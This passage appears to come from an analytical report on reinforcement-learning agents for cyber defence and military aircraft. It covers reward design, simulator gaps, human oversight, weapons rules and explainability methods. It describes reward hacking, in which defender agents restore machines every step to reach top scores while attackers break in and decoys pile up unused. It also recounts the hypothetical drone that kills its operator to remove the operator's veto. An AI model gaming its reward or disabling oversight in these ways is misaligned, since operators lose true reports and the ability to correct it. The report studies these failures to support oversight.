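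Bates and colleagues also measured risk and reliability. In the worst 5% of cases, agents trained with the sparse positive-negative reward averaged 2.16 compromised machines, while those trained with the complex reward averaged 6.52. Scores during training fluctuated more than 20 times as much with dense rewards as with sparse ones. Sparse rewards had a less clear advantage in consistency between training runs, where the dense negative reward did as well as the sparse positive one. The paper's figure of 8.73 compromised machines for the complex reward in one network must be a mistake, because that network has only five machines, but the ranking is the same without it.

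The order of play mattered as much as the reward. With 50 machines, agents trained with the sparse positive reward averaged 0.90 compromised machines when the attacker moved first and 26.98 when the order was random. Real attackers do not take turns, so a score from a fixed order is a poor predictor of how the agents would perform against them.

The MiniCAGE results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The 95% confidence intervals for the averages of 1.29 and 1.41 overlap. In the worst 5% of cases, the standard CAGE reward did better, with 2.02 compromised machines against 3.11 for the sparse positive reward.

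The two rewards also produced different ways of defending:

| Average per 100-step episode in MiniCAGE | Sparse positive | Standard CAGE reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's full control of user hosts | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Attacker's full control of enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Attacker's full control of the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
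| Restores on user hosts | 62.93 | 16.31 |
| Restores on enterprise hosts | 3.01 | 57.36 |

Agents trained with the sparse positive reward kept the attacker among the user computers, which Bates and colleagues consider closer to what a security team wants. This behaviour was partly built into the reward, which in MiniCAGE also required the attacker to be in the user subnet. Agents trained with the standard reward mostly fought the attacker in the enterprise subnet, probably because of the relative weights in the reward formula. Restoring a user host usually loses more reward than it saves.

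The standard agents were better at preventing the worst outcome, disruption of the operational server. The attacker disrupted it about nine times as often against the sparse positive agents as against the standard agents. Against the sparse positive-negative agents, it caused 2.56 disruptions per episode, even though their reward explicitly penalised disruptions. A factory manager might well prefer the standard agents, although Bates and colleagues rank them lower.

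All of these agents used Restore in a way that no network owner would accept. In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive agents used it in 66 of 100 steps, and the standard agents used it in 86 despite the penalty. In Yawning Titan with the attacker moving first, the sparse positive agents restored a machine at every step and received the maximum return of 100, while the attacker broke in about 90 times. No policy could have kept the attacker out in that setting, but someone who saw only the return would have thought the network was never breached.

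Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards tied to the goal, a random order of play, and evaluation by a measure other than the reward. They add that sparse rewards work here partly because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent reaches the rewarded state early. This may not happen in tasks where success comes only at the end of a long effort.

### Rewards written by a language model

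Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, choose the reward values. They used Cyberwheel, another simulator, with a network of 15 machines. The defender could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. They gave the model the baseline rewards, set by human experts, and asked it to make the defender more proactive. They then asked for a second version in which decoys still carried a penalty.

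| Reward, with any recurring amount in brackets | Do nothing | Place a decoy | Remove a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert baseline | 0 | −20 | −1 |
| First proactive version | −5 (−1) | +20 (+2) | −10 (−2) |
| Second proactive version | −5 (−1) | −5 (−0.5) | −10 |

The first version rewards the agent for placing decoys whether or not they fool anyone, and the agent placed many. Against an attacker labelled aggressive, decoys made up 39.5% of the agent's actions before the attacker first did damage, compared with 22.4% under the second version. Against an attacker labelled stealthy, the shares were 35.1% and 34.2%.

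More decoys did not mean better protection, as the first proactive version, which had a bonus for decoys, did not do best against any of the three attackers. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how many steps passed before the attacker first did damage, and reported the number that 95% of episodes exceeded. Against the baseline attacker, it was 15 steps for the expert reward and 11 for both proactive versions. The second proactive version did best against the stealthy attacker, with 18 steps compared with 13 for the other two. It also did best against the aggressive attacker, with 15 steps compared with 12 for the first version and 10 for the expert reward.

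These differences are fragile because each figure comes from only 50 episodes and depends on the two or three fastest attacks. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a defender could switch policies according to the type of attacker it meets. But the three attackers in this experiment behaved alike, since their labels changed only the rewards used in training, so the defender could not have told them apart by their behaviour. The study is better evidence that changing a few reward values can make a defender that used few decoys deploy many. A supervisor who saw only the decoys could easily mistake them for a response to the attacker.

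### What makes a simulator misleading

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop on simulators for cyber defence, held in November 2025 by 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. It divides the gap between simulator and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated machines, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap comes from how designers turn network defence into observations, actions, time steps and rewards, so it would remain even if the simulator copied the network perfectly.

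Simple simulators are fast, but they can contain artefacts, which are regularities that exist only in the software. An agent that relies on an artefact may do very well in training and behave unpredictably elsewhere. For example, a defender trained against a scripted attacker can learn the script without learning to defend against other attackers. If a simulator leaves out ordinary users, the defender may learn to stop attacks by methods that also stop legitimate traffic.

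Some simulators also give the agent what the participants called "magic" observations, such as a list of which machines the attacker controls. No real monitoring tool could supply this reliably, so a tactic that depends on it will fail in use. Fixed time steps can also mislead, because scanning or restoring a real machine may take anywhere from seconds to many minutes while the attack continues.

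Hicks and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. They advise developers to judge the agent by a record of what happened on the network, including which machines the attacker reached and how. Such a record would have exposed the useless Remove actions in CAGE 2, but it requires access to the network's true state, which is available in a simulator but not on a live network.

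Agents can perform worse outside the simulator they were trained in. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, moved attacking agents between simulators without retraining them. Performance did not drop when the two environments were closely matched, but in another case the agents' win rate fell from 60.5% to 45.2%. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which success rates were as low as 66% when agents moved from simulation to emulation, where real software runs on virtual machines.

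Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues trained defenders in a simulator and tested them on 37 virtual machines at a Swedish defence research facility (*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, 2026). An automated attacker had two hours, while simulated users went about their work. One of the RL agents consistently beat a hand-written policy that reacted to every alert. Five people with experience in log analysis scored best of all, and handled false alarms better than any of the agents. The tactics learned in the simulator therefore carried over to some extent, but not well enough to replace the people. Rice and colleagues know of no RL-trained defender that chooses responses on a production network.

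### The drone that did not kill its operator

The best-known military story about a faulty reward describes a test that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's summary, which Gizmodo Australia quotes, described a simulated test in which a drone had to destroy missile sites and a human made the final decision. Training had reinforced the drone's preference for destroying the sites. In the story, the drone killed its operator because the operator tried to override the mission.

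Hamilton then told the society that he "misspoke", according to a news report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023). In a correction reprinted in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, the society called the story a "thought experiment" from outside the military. It quoted Hamilton as saying "We've never run that experiment" and added that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated.

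Hamilton still thought the outcome plausible. An agent that gains points for destroying sites and loses none for harming its operator could score higher by removing the operator's veto. But it could learn this only in a simulator that let the drone attack the operator and then allowed strikes without a response from the operator. If every strike needed explicit approval, the agent could earn no more points after killing the operator.

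## What military oversight requires and where opaque tactics defeat it

In Hamilton's story, a person had to approve each of the drone's strikes. In current trials of uncrewed and AI-flown aircraft, agents decide when to turn, climb or dive without a person approving each decision, so supervisors have to judge the agents' tactics in some other way.

### Agents in the air and on networks

In November 2026 the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced that its own agents had flown a Gripen E, an operational fighter, in beyond-visual-range combat scenarios. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that the agents accumulated millions of simulated flight hours and learned through "continuous evaluation of their actions against defined objectives". This description is close to a definition of RL, but Saab mentions only "various AI techniques".

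In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced the results of missile-evasion flights in the X-62A, a modified F-16. According to The Aviationist (2026), the project involved billions of simulated missions and more than 100 test points, which are planned conditions for collecting data. Engineers revised the software and loaded it onto the aircraft within hours. Test pilots on board could disengage the agent. The Aviationist does not mention RL, although simulation on this scale is typical of it. It also does not give the training method for the agents that flew the X-62A in December 2022, some of them in simulated dogfights for DARPA.

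The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) programme is developing uncrewed aircraft to fight alongside crewed ones. Its first models taxi, take off, patrol between set waypoints and land by themselves, and The Aviationist expects later ones to evade missiles. Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, expects that an agent could one day control the aircraft from engine start to the return to base, leaving target selection and weapons to people. Search calls the agent a "trained model" in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) but does not specify the kind of training.

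The methods for building cyber defence agents with RL are public. In their 2023 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn and colleagues called RL the leading approach to such agents but found none in operational use. Rice and colleagues' audit suggests that this was still true in 2026.

Outsiders can study the training of agents that nobody relies on yet, but very little is public about the agents that fly real fighters. Reviewers need that detail because how an agent was trained or programmed affects what they should look for. An agent that follows written rules can have a bug, but only an agent trained with a reward can have learned to exploit that reward.

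### Approving an agent before use

Lohn and colleagues drew six requirements for a trustworthy cyber defence agent from 23 interviews with officials, researchers, company staff and lawyers. One, transferability, requires an agent to work in real environments that do not exactly match its training. Before anyone approves an agent, testers need to know in which environments it will still perform well.

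Testers cannot try every situation, so they use their understanding of why a tactic works to choose which ones to test. If engineers know that a manoeuvre defeats a missile by forcing it to turn more tightly than it can, they will test it against more agile missiles and mostly ignore the time of day. Suppose ten conditions might affect the manoeuvre and each has three settings, giving 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Engineers who know that only two of the conditions matter have nine combinations to test. If the tactic is opaque, they do not know which conditions matter and cannot rule out that it fails in one of the thousands of combinations they never tried.

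Repeating a test gives a firm answer only about the conditions in it. If an agent succeeds in all of n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

A hundred trials without a failure, about as many as the X-62A project had test points, are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. Testers would need about 3,000 such trials to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Both estimates also assume that the trials are a fair sample of what the agent will meet in use, and that assumption is in doubt.

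Lockheed's project included algorithms that measured how closely the agent's behaviour in flight matched its behaviour in simulation. A close match is good evidence that the simulator was accurate for the conditions flown. It does not show whether the tactic would still work if the missile were different or the enemy had watched the flights.

Quick software updates also make approval harder. Engineers who understand a tactic can often argue that a small change to the software leaves it intact. If they don't understand it, results from before an update are evidence only about the earlier version of the agent. Search warns that a bug in the latest update could undo even the most extensive training. It proposes that simulators give operators a map of how reliable the agent is at each task, and adds that operators must also compare the quality of sensor data in training with what the aircraft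 receives on live missions.

### Correcting an agent during use

Aircrews have traditionally treated surprising behaviour as a malfunction. This makes sense with rule-based software, which should do only what its programmers specified. Search argues that it does not make sense with agents, whose behaviour can be "both correct and unexpected". An operator who overrides every surprise loses the improvisation that the Air Force is paying for, but accepting them all will eventually mean accepting a fault. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for CCAs. Search has reviewed them and found nothing that would help an operator tell whether an agent behaving oddly is "smart or broken".

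The problem appeared even in a task that an ordinary autopilot could do with fixed rules. On the first live flight of the software that all CCA types share, the agent had to hold an altitude and airspeed inside an area on a map and work out which way to turn to stay there. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search ordered it onto a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of another unexpected turn and a collision. A specialist was on call throughout the flight, which will not be the case in combat.

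Search treats that surprise as a fault. The article's other example, an agent that cuts a corner of its patrol area to cover more ground, is hypothetical, so the article gives no case from flight of surprising behaviour that turned out to be correct. The missile-evasion agent's reversed bank may be one, though its merit is untested.

Whether to override depends on the odds and the stakes. Let p be the probability that a surprising action is a fault, C the loss if the operator lets a fault continue, and V the loss if the operator stops a good action. Overriding is the better choice when

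pC > (1 − p)V, that is, when p > V / (V + C)

On a test flight, a collision would be a disaster and a clever turn is worth almost nothing. If the harm from a collision (C) is 99 times the value of the turn (V), the operator should step in whenever the chance of a fault is above 1%, so it was sensible for Search to intervene even without knowing why the agent had turned. In combat, the same turn might draw an enemy away from a human pilot, which would raise V. If V equals C, the operator should override only when a fault is more likely than not.

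An operator who knows what a tactic is for can estimate p for the action in progress. If the tactic is opaque, the best available estimate is an average over past surprises, and a new aircraft may have produced very few. The operator then has to rely on intuition, and Search predicts that people under stress will reject whatever they do not understand.

Operators may also have no time to judge. Search describes a pilot who is racing to intercept an enemy fighter and can send the accompanying agent only one command every five minutes. An agent that adjusted its controls ten times a second, as Heron's did in AlphaDogfight, would make 3,000 decisions between commands. An operator in a command centre might have more attention to spare, but *Cockpit or Command Center?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats it as an open question whether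 pilots or command centres should direct these aircraft.

Two more of Lohn and colleagues' requirements apply at this stage. Observability means the operator receives enough data to follow the situation, and directability means the operator can redirect or stop the agent. A designer can meet both without making the tactic clearer. The operator may then see everything the agent is doing and have a working override, but not know whether to use it. Directability can also fail without warning, as it did in CAGE 4 when the simulator discarded a supervisor's orders to busy agents.

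### Accounting for an agent afterwards

After an accident or an unlawful attack, commanders and investigators need to know why the agent acted as it did. Lohn and colleagues call this auditability and ask for logs that archive an agent's "decisions and rationale". An RL agent's decisions are easy to log, including what it observed, the action it took and the probability its policy gave that action. But the policy does not produce a rationale, so any reasons in the log are someone's later reconstruction.

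Investigators can still learn a good deal by feeding the recorded situation back to the agent, changing one input at a time and seeing when the action changes. If the agent fires at a truck only when another vehicle is close behind it, the action evidently depended on the second vehicle. The experiment does not show whether the agent had learned something true about convoys or a regularity in its simulator. The hardware differences reported by Pope and colleagues can also prevent the exact replay that the experiment needs.

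Lohn and colleagues want the logs to help show that an agent's actions were lawful and proportionate. Judging proportionality under the laws of war means comparing the civilian harm expected from an attack with the expected military advantage. An RL agent's standard value estimate adds all expected gains and losses into one number, so a value of 3.7 could mean a small advantage with no expected harm, or a large advantage with a great deal of harm. It would help if developers trained the agent to estimate the two separately.

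Opaque tactics also make responsibility harder to assign. A commander who understood and approved the agent's tactics can answer for the result. If the commander could not have foreseen the action, the blame may move back to whoever approved the agent, who may have had only a table of test results. Investigations become less useful as well. Crash investigators look for a cause so that engineers can remove it from the whole fleet. Aircraft with the same software share the same policy and any flaws in it, and unless investigators find the cause, nobody can be sure that retraining has removed the flaw.

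### What the rules require

The main American rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. One official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless the weapon qualifies for an exemption. Before the revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that, contrary to common belief, the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", and that it exempted cyber weapons.

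In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO adopted explainability and traceability as one of its principles for responsible use. Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own principles in 2022 and called the corresponding one "understanding".

Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, a group of government experts has worked for years on a draft text about autonomous weapons. The December 2025 version, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), would have states ensure individual accountability through a human chain of command and train personnel in what a weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do. In September 2026 the experts argued over whether to require that these weapons be predictable and explainable. The last row of the table quotes one delegation's compromise from a United Nations transcript.

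| Text | Operative words | What they leave undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, on control | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Which level is appropriate, and whether a person can exercise judgement without knowing the reasons for a tactic |
| Directive 3000.09, on interfaces | "readily understandable to trained operators" and "transparent feedback on system status" | Whether a system's status includes its reasons |
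| NATO's principles | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | To whom, and in how much detail |
| Britain's principles | "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | Who is relevant, and what counts as understanding |
| UN draft, December 2025 | "understandable human-machine interfaces" | Whether the tactics must be understandable as well as the screen |
| Proposal by one delegation, September 2026 | "sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable" | How anyone would measure what is sufficient |

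An agent with an opaque strategy could satisfy most of this wording. Its display could show fuel, position, mode and target clearly to any trained operator while the aircraft turned in a direction nobody could explain. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required "traceable" feedback on system status, and the 2023 version changed this to "transparent". "Traceable" could have meant that an operator should be able to follow an output back to its source. It is unclear whether the drafters intended any difference.

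Words like "appropriate" are defensible because a system that shoots down incoming rockets and one that selects targets in a city need different amounts of human understanding, and a single standard would suit neither. Each review then has to set its own standard. The September 2026 compromise is vague about how explainable a weapon should be, but it does give the purpose, which is "to inform the human judgment" and keep the weapon's effects lawful. Reviewers could test whether a weapon is explainable enough by asking operators to make that judgement in an exercise and checking how often they get it right.

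Diplomats also disagree about what control means. According to the United Nations, Turkey said in the same session that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), from a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, treats users' "functional understanding" of a system as a key part of meaningful human control. Functional understanding presumably means knowing what a system will do and when it will fail, even if the user does not know how it works inside. An opaque tactic threatens even this modest level of understanding, because an operator who does not know what the tactic depends on cannot easily tell when it will fail.

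In November 2026 the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them. But the conference works by consensus, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented a mandate. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that "negotiate" became "elaborate" at about half past three on the final morning. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. For at least the next two years, regulation will have to come mostly from national rules.

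The American rule is under revision. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) describes. One stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary that the existing directive ensures weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area, can be stopped and resist manipulation by an enemy. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or restricted operators' judgement (Gallego, 2026). Shorter testing would be especially harmful for opaque agents, because testers have little other evidence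 to rely on.

The directive also covers only weapons, a gap that changing its wording on interfaces would not close. A planning system that recommends a campaign to a general does not select or engage targets, although its advice could affect far more lives than a single aircraft could. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain from detecting a target to striking it as a weapon system, but even that definition might not cover a system that only proposes strategy.

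### The commander's dilemma

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) worry that when AI gives strategic advice, commanders may carry out its plan without understanding it. Most writing on military AI is instead about the risks of machines that carry out human orders. Hill holds a chair at the US Army War College, and Blair is an officer at US Army Cyber Command.

They predict that advanced AI will far surpass people's strategic judgement in some complex domains, because it can find patterns in enormous datasets and explore through RL and self-play without human habits. They claim that the more creative an AI's judgement is, the harder it will be for commanders to understand immediately. They think explanations will not solve this, because an AI system can produce a plausible account that has little to do with its actual computation, and nobody in a war has time to check. Commanders will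 therefore have to either act on advice they do not understand or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who uses AI more boldly.

The argument depends on a trade-off between creativity and comprehensibility, for which Hill and Blair give only two examples. One is move 37, and the other is AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, whose play top players called "unimaginably unusual". Both were strange and successful, which is why people remember them. Demonstrating a trade-off would require a study that rates many strategies for creativity and comprehensibility, including clever ones that people grasped at once and baffling ones that failed, and Hill and Blair cite none.

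Part of Hill and Blair's claim is also true by definition, because they speak of "creativity and non-obviousness" together, and a non-obvious plan is one that people do not grasp immediately. The claim is further limited to "immediate" understanding. Fan Hui needed about ten seconds to see how move 37 worked with the other stones. A pilot in a dogfight does not have ten seconds, but staff officers often spend days or weeks on a campaign plan. Hill and Blair place their dilemma at the operational and strategic levels of war, where there is usually the most time to study a strange proposal. They reply that robotic, cyber and electronic warfare are speeding up decisions at those levels too, which is a forecast that may prove right.

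The games and trials already described suggest that training without human examples sometimes produces strong play whose reasons people find late or only in part. Move 37 still puzzled Fan months later, and Dota 2 professionals copied habits they could not yet justify. But people soon saw the point of Lee Sedol's move 78 and of Heron's head-on attack, and the AlphaDogfight agents that rediscovered ordinary fighter manoeuvres became stronger and easier to follow at the same time. A commander should expect to meet a hard-to-understand plan occasionally, though the evidence does not show that the best plan will usually be of this kind.

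Hill and Blair's historical example weakens their argument. In 1863 General Ulysses S. Grant cut his army loose from its supply lines to attack the city of Vicksburg from the rear. General William Tecumseh Sherman thought the plan reckless but followed orders, and the city fell. Both men were experts, and Sherman understood the plan well enough to object that it would leave the army in a trap. He could put that objection to Grant, whom he knew and trusted. A commander given an opaque plan cannot identify the point of disagreement as Sherman did.

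The other half of the dilemma, the risk of defeat, assumes that the plan nobody can follow is really the better one. Suppose that a plan the staff understand would succeed 60% of the time. An opaque plan would succeed 70% of the time if the simulator behind it is accurate, and 30% of the time if it is not. With q as the probability that the simulator is accurate, the opaque plan is the better choice when

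0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) > 0.6, that is, when q > 0.75

The commander can make this choice without understanding the plan, but needs a good reason to be at least 75% confident in the simulator. In Go, the simulator is the game itself, so q is 1. A model of a real war has to represent morale, weather, deception and an enemy who has never fought this campaign before, so 75% would be very optimistic.

Hill and Blair also cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study that simulated a crisis over Taiwan. Leaders hesitated to act on an AI system's recommendations while they questioned its logic. Hill and Blair count this hesitation as a drawback. It was one if the recommendations were good, but if some were bad, the leaders were right to question them, and oversight exists to allow that.

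The dilemma is therefore a real possibility, though Hill and Blair describe it as a certainty. It becomes serious when the opaque plan is much better than any plan people understand, there is good independent evidence that it is better, and there is no time to study it. The second condition is the hardest to meet. Hill and Blair recognise this and propose cross-checks between independently developed AI systems to supply the evidence.

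### Trust earned by results

Many people in the armed forces would reply to Search, and to Hill and Blair, that a system should be trusted if it works in thorough testing. Hill and Blair partly agree, writing that "trust is earned through results". Defense News reported in July 2026 that Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, expects simulations and exercises to be key to operators' trust in CCAs. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, told a conference in September 2026 that soldiers facing a swarm of drones have seconds to react and must already trust their equipment. Epirus has an interest in that trust, but Hiatt's point about time is sound.

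There is a good case for judging a tactic by its test results rather than by an explanation of why it works. Few pilots could derive the guidance law of the missiles they fire, but they rely on those missiles because they have hit their targets in trials. A convincing but false explanation can be worse than none, because it leads people to trust a tactic where they shouldn't, whereas a miss on a test range is hard to explain away. People are also often poor at explaining their own skills, yet air forces certify pilots largely on how they fly.

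Unlike other complex weapons, an opaque learned tactic is not understood even by its designers. A pilot cannot explain a missile's guidance, but its designers can. They know which targets it will miss and why, and they use that knowledge to test it in the conditions where it is most likely to fail. The designers of an opaque tactic cannot choose trials this way, so their tests cover fewer of those conditions, even though the results may look the same on paper.

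Results are a good basis for trust when the trials are numerous, resemble the conditions of use, measure the right thing and apply to the version in service. Missile evasion comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Engineers can fly the same scenario repeatedly and see whether the simulated missile hits, and the physics of flight will not change between the trial and the war. Cyber defence meets them less well, because the CAGE scores measured something different from what a network owner wants, and a real network changes every week.

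Even good trial results are less reliable when the enemy is intelligent. Suppose that an agent wins every time in 99 of 100 equally likely situations and loses every time in the last. Testers who sample at random will report a success rate of about 99%, but an enemy who discovers the last situation and can bring it about will win every time. A commander can use average results to predict how the agent will cope with weather, terrain and chance, but not with an enemy who is looking for the situation where it fails. Had the designers understood why the agent loses in that situation, they might have found it before the enemy did.

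Results help least with the kind of decision that Hill and Blair have in mind. An armed force may fight a given campaign only once, so it cannot test the plan repeatedly against the real enemy. Its only results come from simulators and exercises, and the commander must also judge how accurate those are. Sherman could at least draw on Grant's record in earlier battles. Such a record is some evidence about a general, who can explain how the new plan differs from the old ones. An AI system's success in earlier campaigns would be weaker evidence for its next plan, because nobody could tell whether that plan relied on the same things as the earlier ones.

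## Explaining an agent's decisions and approximating its policy

Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to find out from the agent itself what an opaque tactic depends on, which a commander cannot learn from good test results. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from 2024 or earlier and finds that researchers still do not agree on how to classify their methods. The survey sorts the methods by whether they explain one action, a sequence of events or the whole policy. Methods that explain one action usually leave the agent as it is and add a display for the operator. Methods that explain the whole policy often train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the agent.

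### Inputs that affect a decision

A saliency map shows how strongly each input affects a network's output. To make one, the software alters each input in a single observation slightly and measures how much the output changes. For a picture, it blurs or masks one small region at a time. The operator sees a heatmap over the picture, or a bar chart with one bar per input.

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, made such charts for a simulated aircraft. It had to cross a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide without entering a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step the agent could turn five degrees left, turn five degrees right or fly straight on. The height of each bar came from

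saliency of input i = |∂Qmax / ∂si|

where Qmax is the value of the action the agent rates highest and si is one input, such as the heading. In the flight they describe, the bars for the no-fly zone's coordinates peaked between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed the zone. The bar for the target dominated after that. Mehmeti and colleagues conclude that the agent moved its priority from safety to reaching the goal.

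The charts are weak evidence for that conclusion. The zone stayed in the same place throughout, so the agent never needed its coordinates and could have learned a fixed detour. Moving the zone would have tested the claim. The formula is also a poor guide to why the agent chose one turn over another. If a small change in one input raises the values of turning left and turning right equally, that input gets a tall bar even though the choice stays the same. Measuring the effect on the difference between the two values would avoid this problem.

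In feature ablation, researchers blank out one group of an agent's inputs, run the agent again and compare its scores. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* on defenders they had trained for CAGE 2, the simulated factory network. They wanted to know whether the agents were really defending the network or only protecting it as a side effect of some unintended objective.

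The defender observes four bits for each machine. Two describe activity such as scans, and two give the attacker's level of access. Against the Meander attacker, the defender scored an average of −17.71 with full information. Its average fell to −44.70 without the data on scans and to −781.23 without the data on access. Two other defenders, trained against the B-line attacker, also received a signal showing whether their last action had succeeded. Hiding that signal made their losses two to three times as large.

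Foley and colleagues checked the ranking with SHAP, a method from game theory that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Each input's share is the average change in the output when that input is added to the others, taken over the different orders in which they could be added. Access again ranked first and scans second. Foley and colleagues infer that the agents "are aware that they need to remove the attackers from hosts".

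That claim goes further than the data support. The reward in CAGE 2 depends on the attacker's access, so a defender that exploited the reward would also fail without this information. The ablation is better evidence of a practical weakness. If the sensor that reports access breaks, or an attacker tampers with it, this defender will probably fail, and its operator should know that before relying on the defender.

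### Splitting the reward into parts

An agent normally learns a single value for each action, which merges everything it expects to gain and lose. Reward splitting, which researchers call reward decomposition, keeps the parts separate. The designer names the parts before training, and the agent learns one value for each:

R(s, a) = Σ Rc(s, a) and Q(s, a) = Σ Qc(s, a)

where c runs over the named parts. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) displays the values as "reward bars", one for each part of each action. The parts do not need separate agents. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a single network whose lower layers serve all the parts, and reports that in a driving simulation this agent learned about as well as an ordinary one.

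Suppose an uncrewed aircraft can attack an enemy or withdraw, and its designer has split the reward into four parts. The values are invented.

| Part of the reward | Attack | Withdraw | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the enemy | 4.0 | 1.0 | +3.0 |
| Being hit | −3.5 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| Fuel | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Leaving the patrol area | 0.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Total | 0.0 | −0.8 | +0.8 |

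The agent attacks because of the penalty for leaving the patrol area. The last column shows that the expected gains and losses of the fight cancel out, but an operator who saw only the totals might assume that the agent expected to win. Without the penalty, withdrawing would be ahead by 0.2, so the operator has a good reason to order a withdrawal if the boundary does not matter that day. The 0.2 is only a guide, because an agent trained without the penalty would also fly differently after this decision.

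*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same subtraction to Gopher, an Atari game in which a farmer guards a garden against a gopher. In one state the agent moved left without striking, although it could have done both at once. Moving left alone scored 0.396 higher than doing both on the part of the reward for the gopher and 0.047 lower on the part for the ground, so the paper attributes the choice to the gopher.

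*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) divides each part further by the time step at which the agent expects to receive it. In the earlier discounting example, this would replace the single value of 3.70 with a loss of 2 now and an expected gain of 7 four steps later, making the sacrifice much easier to recognise. An observer could then tell a calculated risk from a blunder. However, the display would look the same if the simulator had exaggerated the odds.

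Reward splitting is probably the most useful of these methods for a military operator, because the parts can match the things a commander has to weigh. If civilian harm were a separate part, investigators could see its value, which a single total hides. The method is least useful where the reward has only one part. AlphaGo's reward depended only on the result of the game, so move 37 would have produced a single bar. The sparse rewards that Bates and colleagues recommend for cyber defence also leave little to split, so designers may have to choose between a reward that trains a good defender and one that helps explain the defender's decisions.

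### Comparing the chosen action with alternatives

A counterfactual explanation compares what happened with something that did not happen. One kind changes the action and estimates the reward the agent would have received if it had turned right instead of left. Another changes the situation and identifies the smallest difference that would have made the agent turn right. Saulières notes that RL research has neglected the second kind.

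In *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI*, Kar, Dey and colleagues (2025) compared an agent's actions in a two-dimensional simulation they built. The agent flies a fighter that has to reach and shoot a target, and either fight or avoid one enemy aircraft. It receives 13 inputs, such as its heading and the distances to the target and the enemy, and can hold its course, turn left or right, accelerate, decelerate or shoot. The reward is 200 for hitting the target and 100 for hitting the enemy, with a penalty of 1,000 for failing the mission and smaller amounts for progress and ammunition. After a million training steps, the agent succeeded in 825 of 1,000 test episodes.

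The heatmap by Kar and colleagues pairs each action the agent chose with each action it could have taken instead. Each cell shows the average reward over the 1,000 episodes, and darker cells mean higher rewards. When the agent shot, shooting earned more than the alternatives would have. Decelerating earned little, which the researchers attribute to the enemy's attacks on a slow aircraft.

The agent can hit the target only by shooting, so the result for shooting largely restates the reward. The explanation for decelerating is more informative, because an engineer could test it by forcing the agent to slow down and counting how often the enemy shot it. Kar and colleagues also report that turning left is consistently better than its alternatives, but they do not mention turning right. The targets appeared in random places, so it is hard to see a tactical reason for favouring one side. The difference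 could come from the starting position or a quirk of training, but Kar and colleagues do not investigate it.

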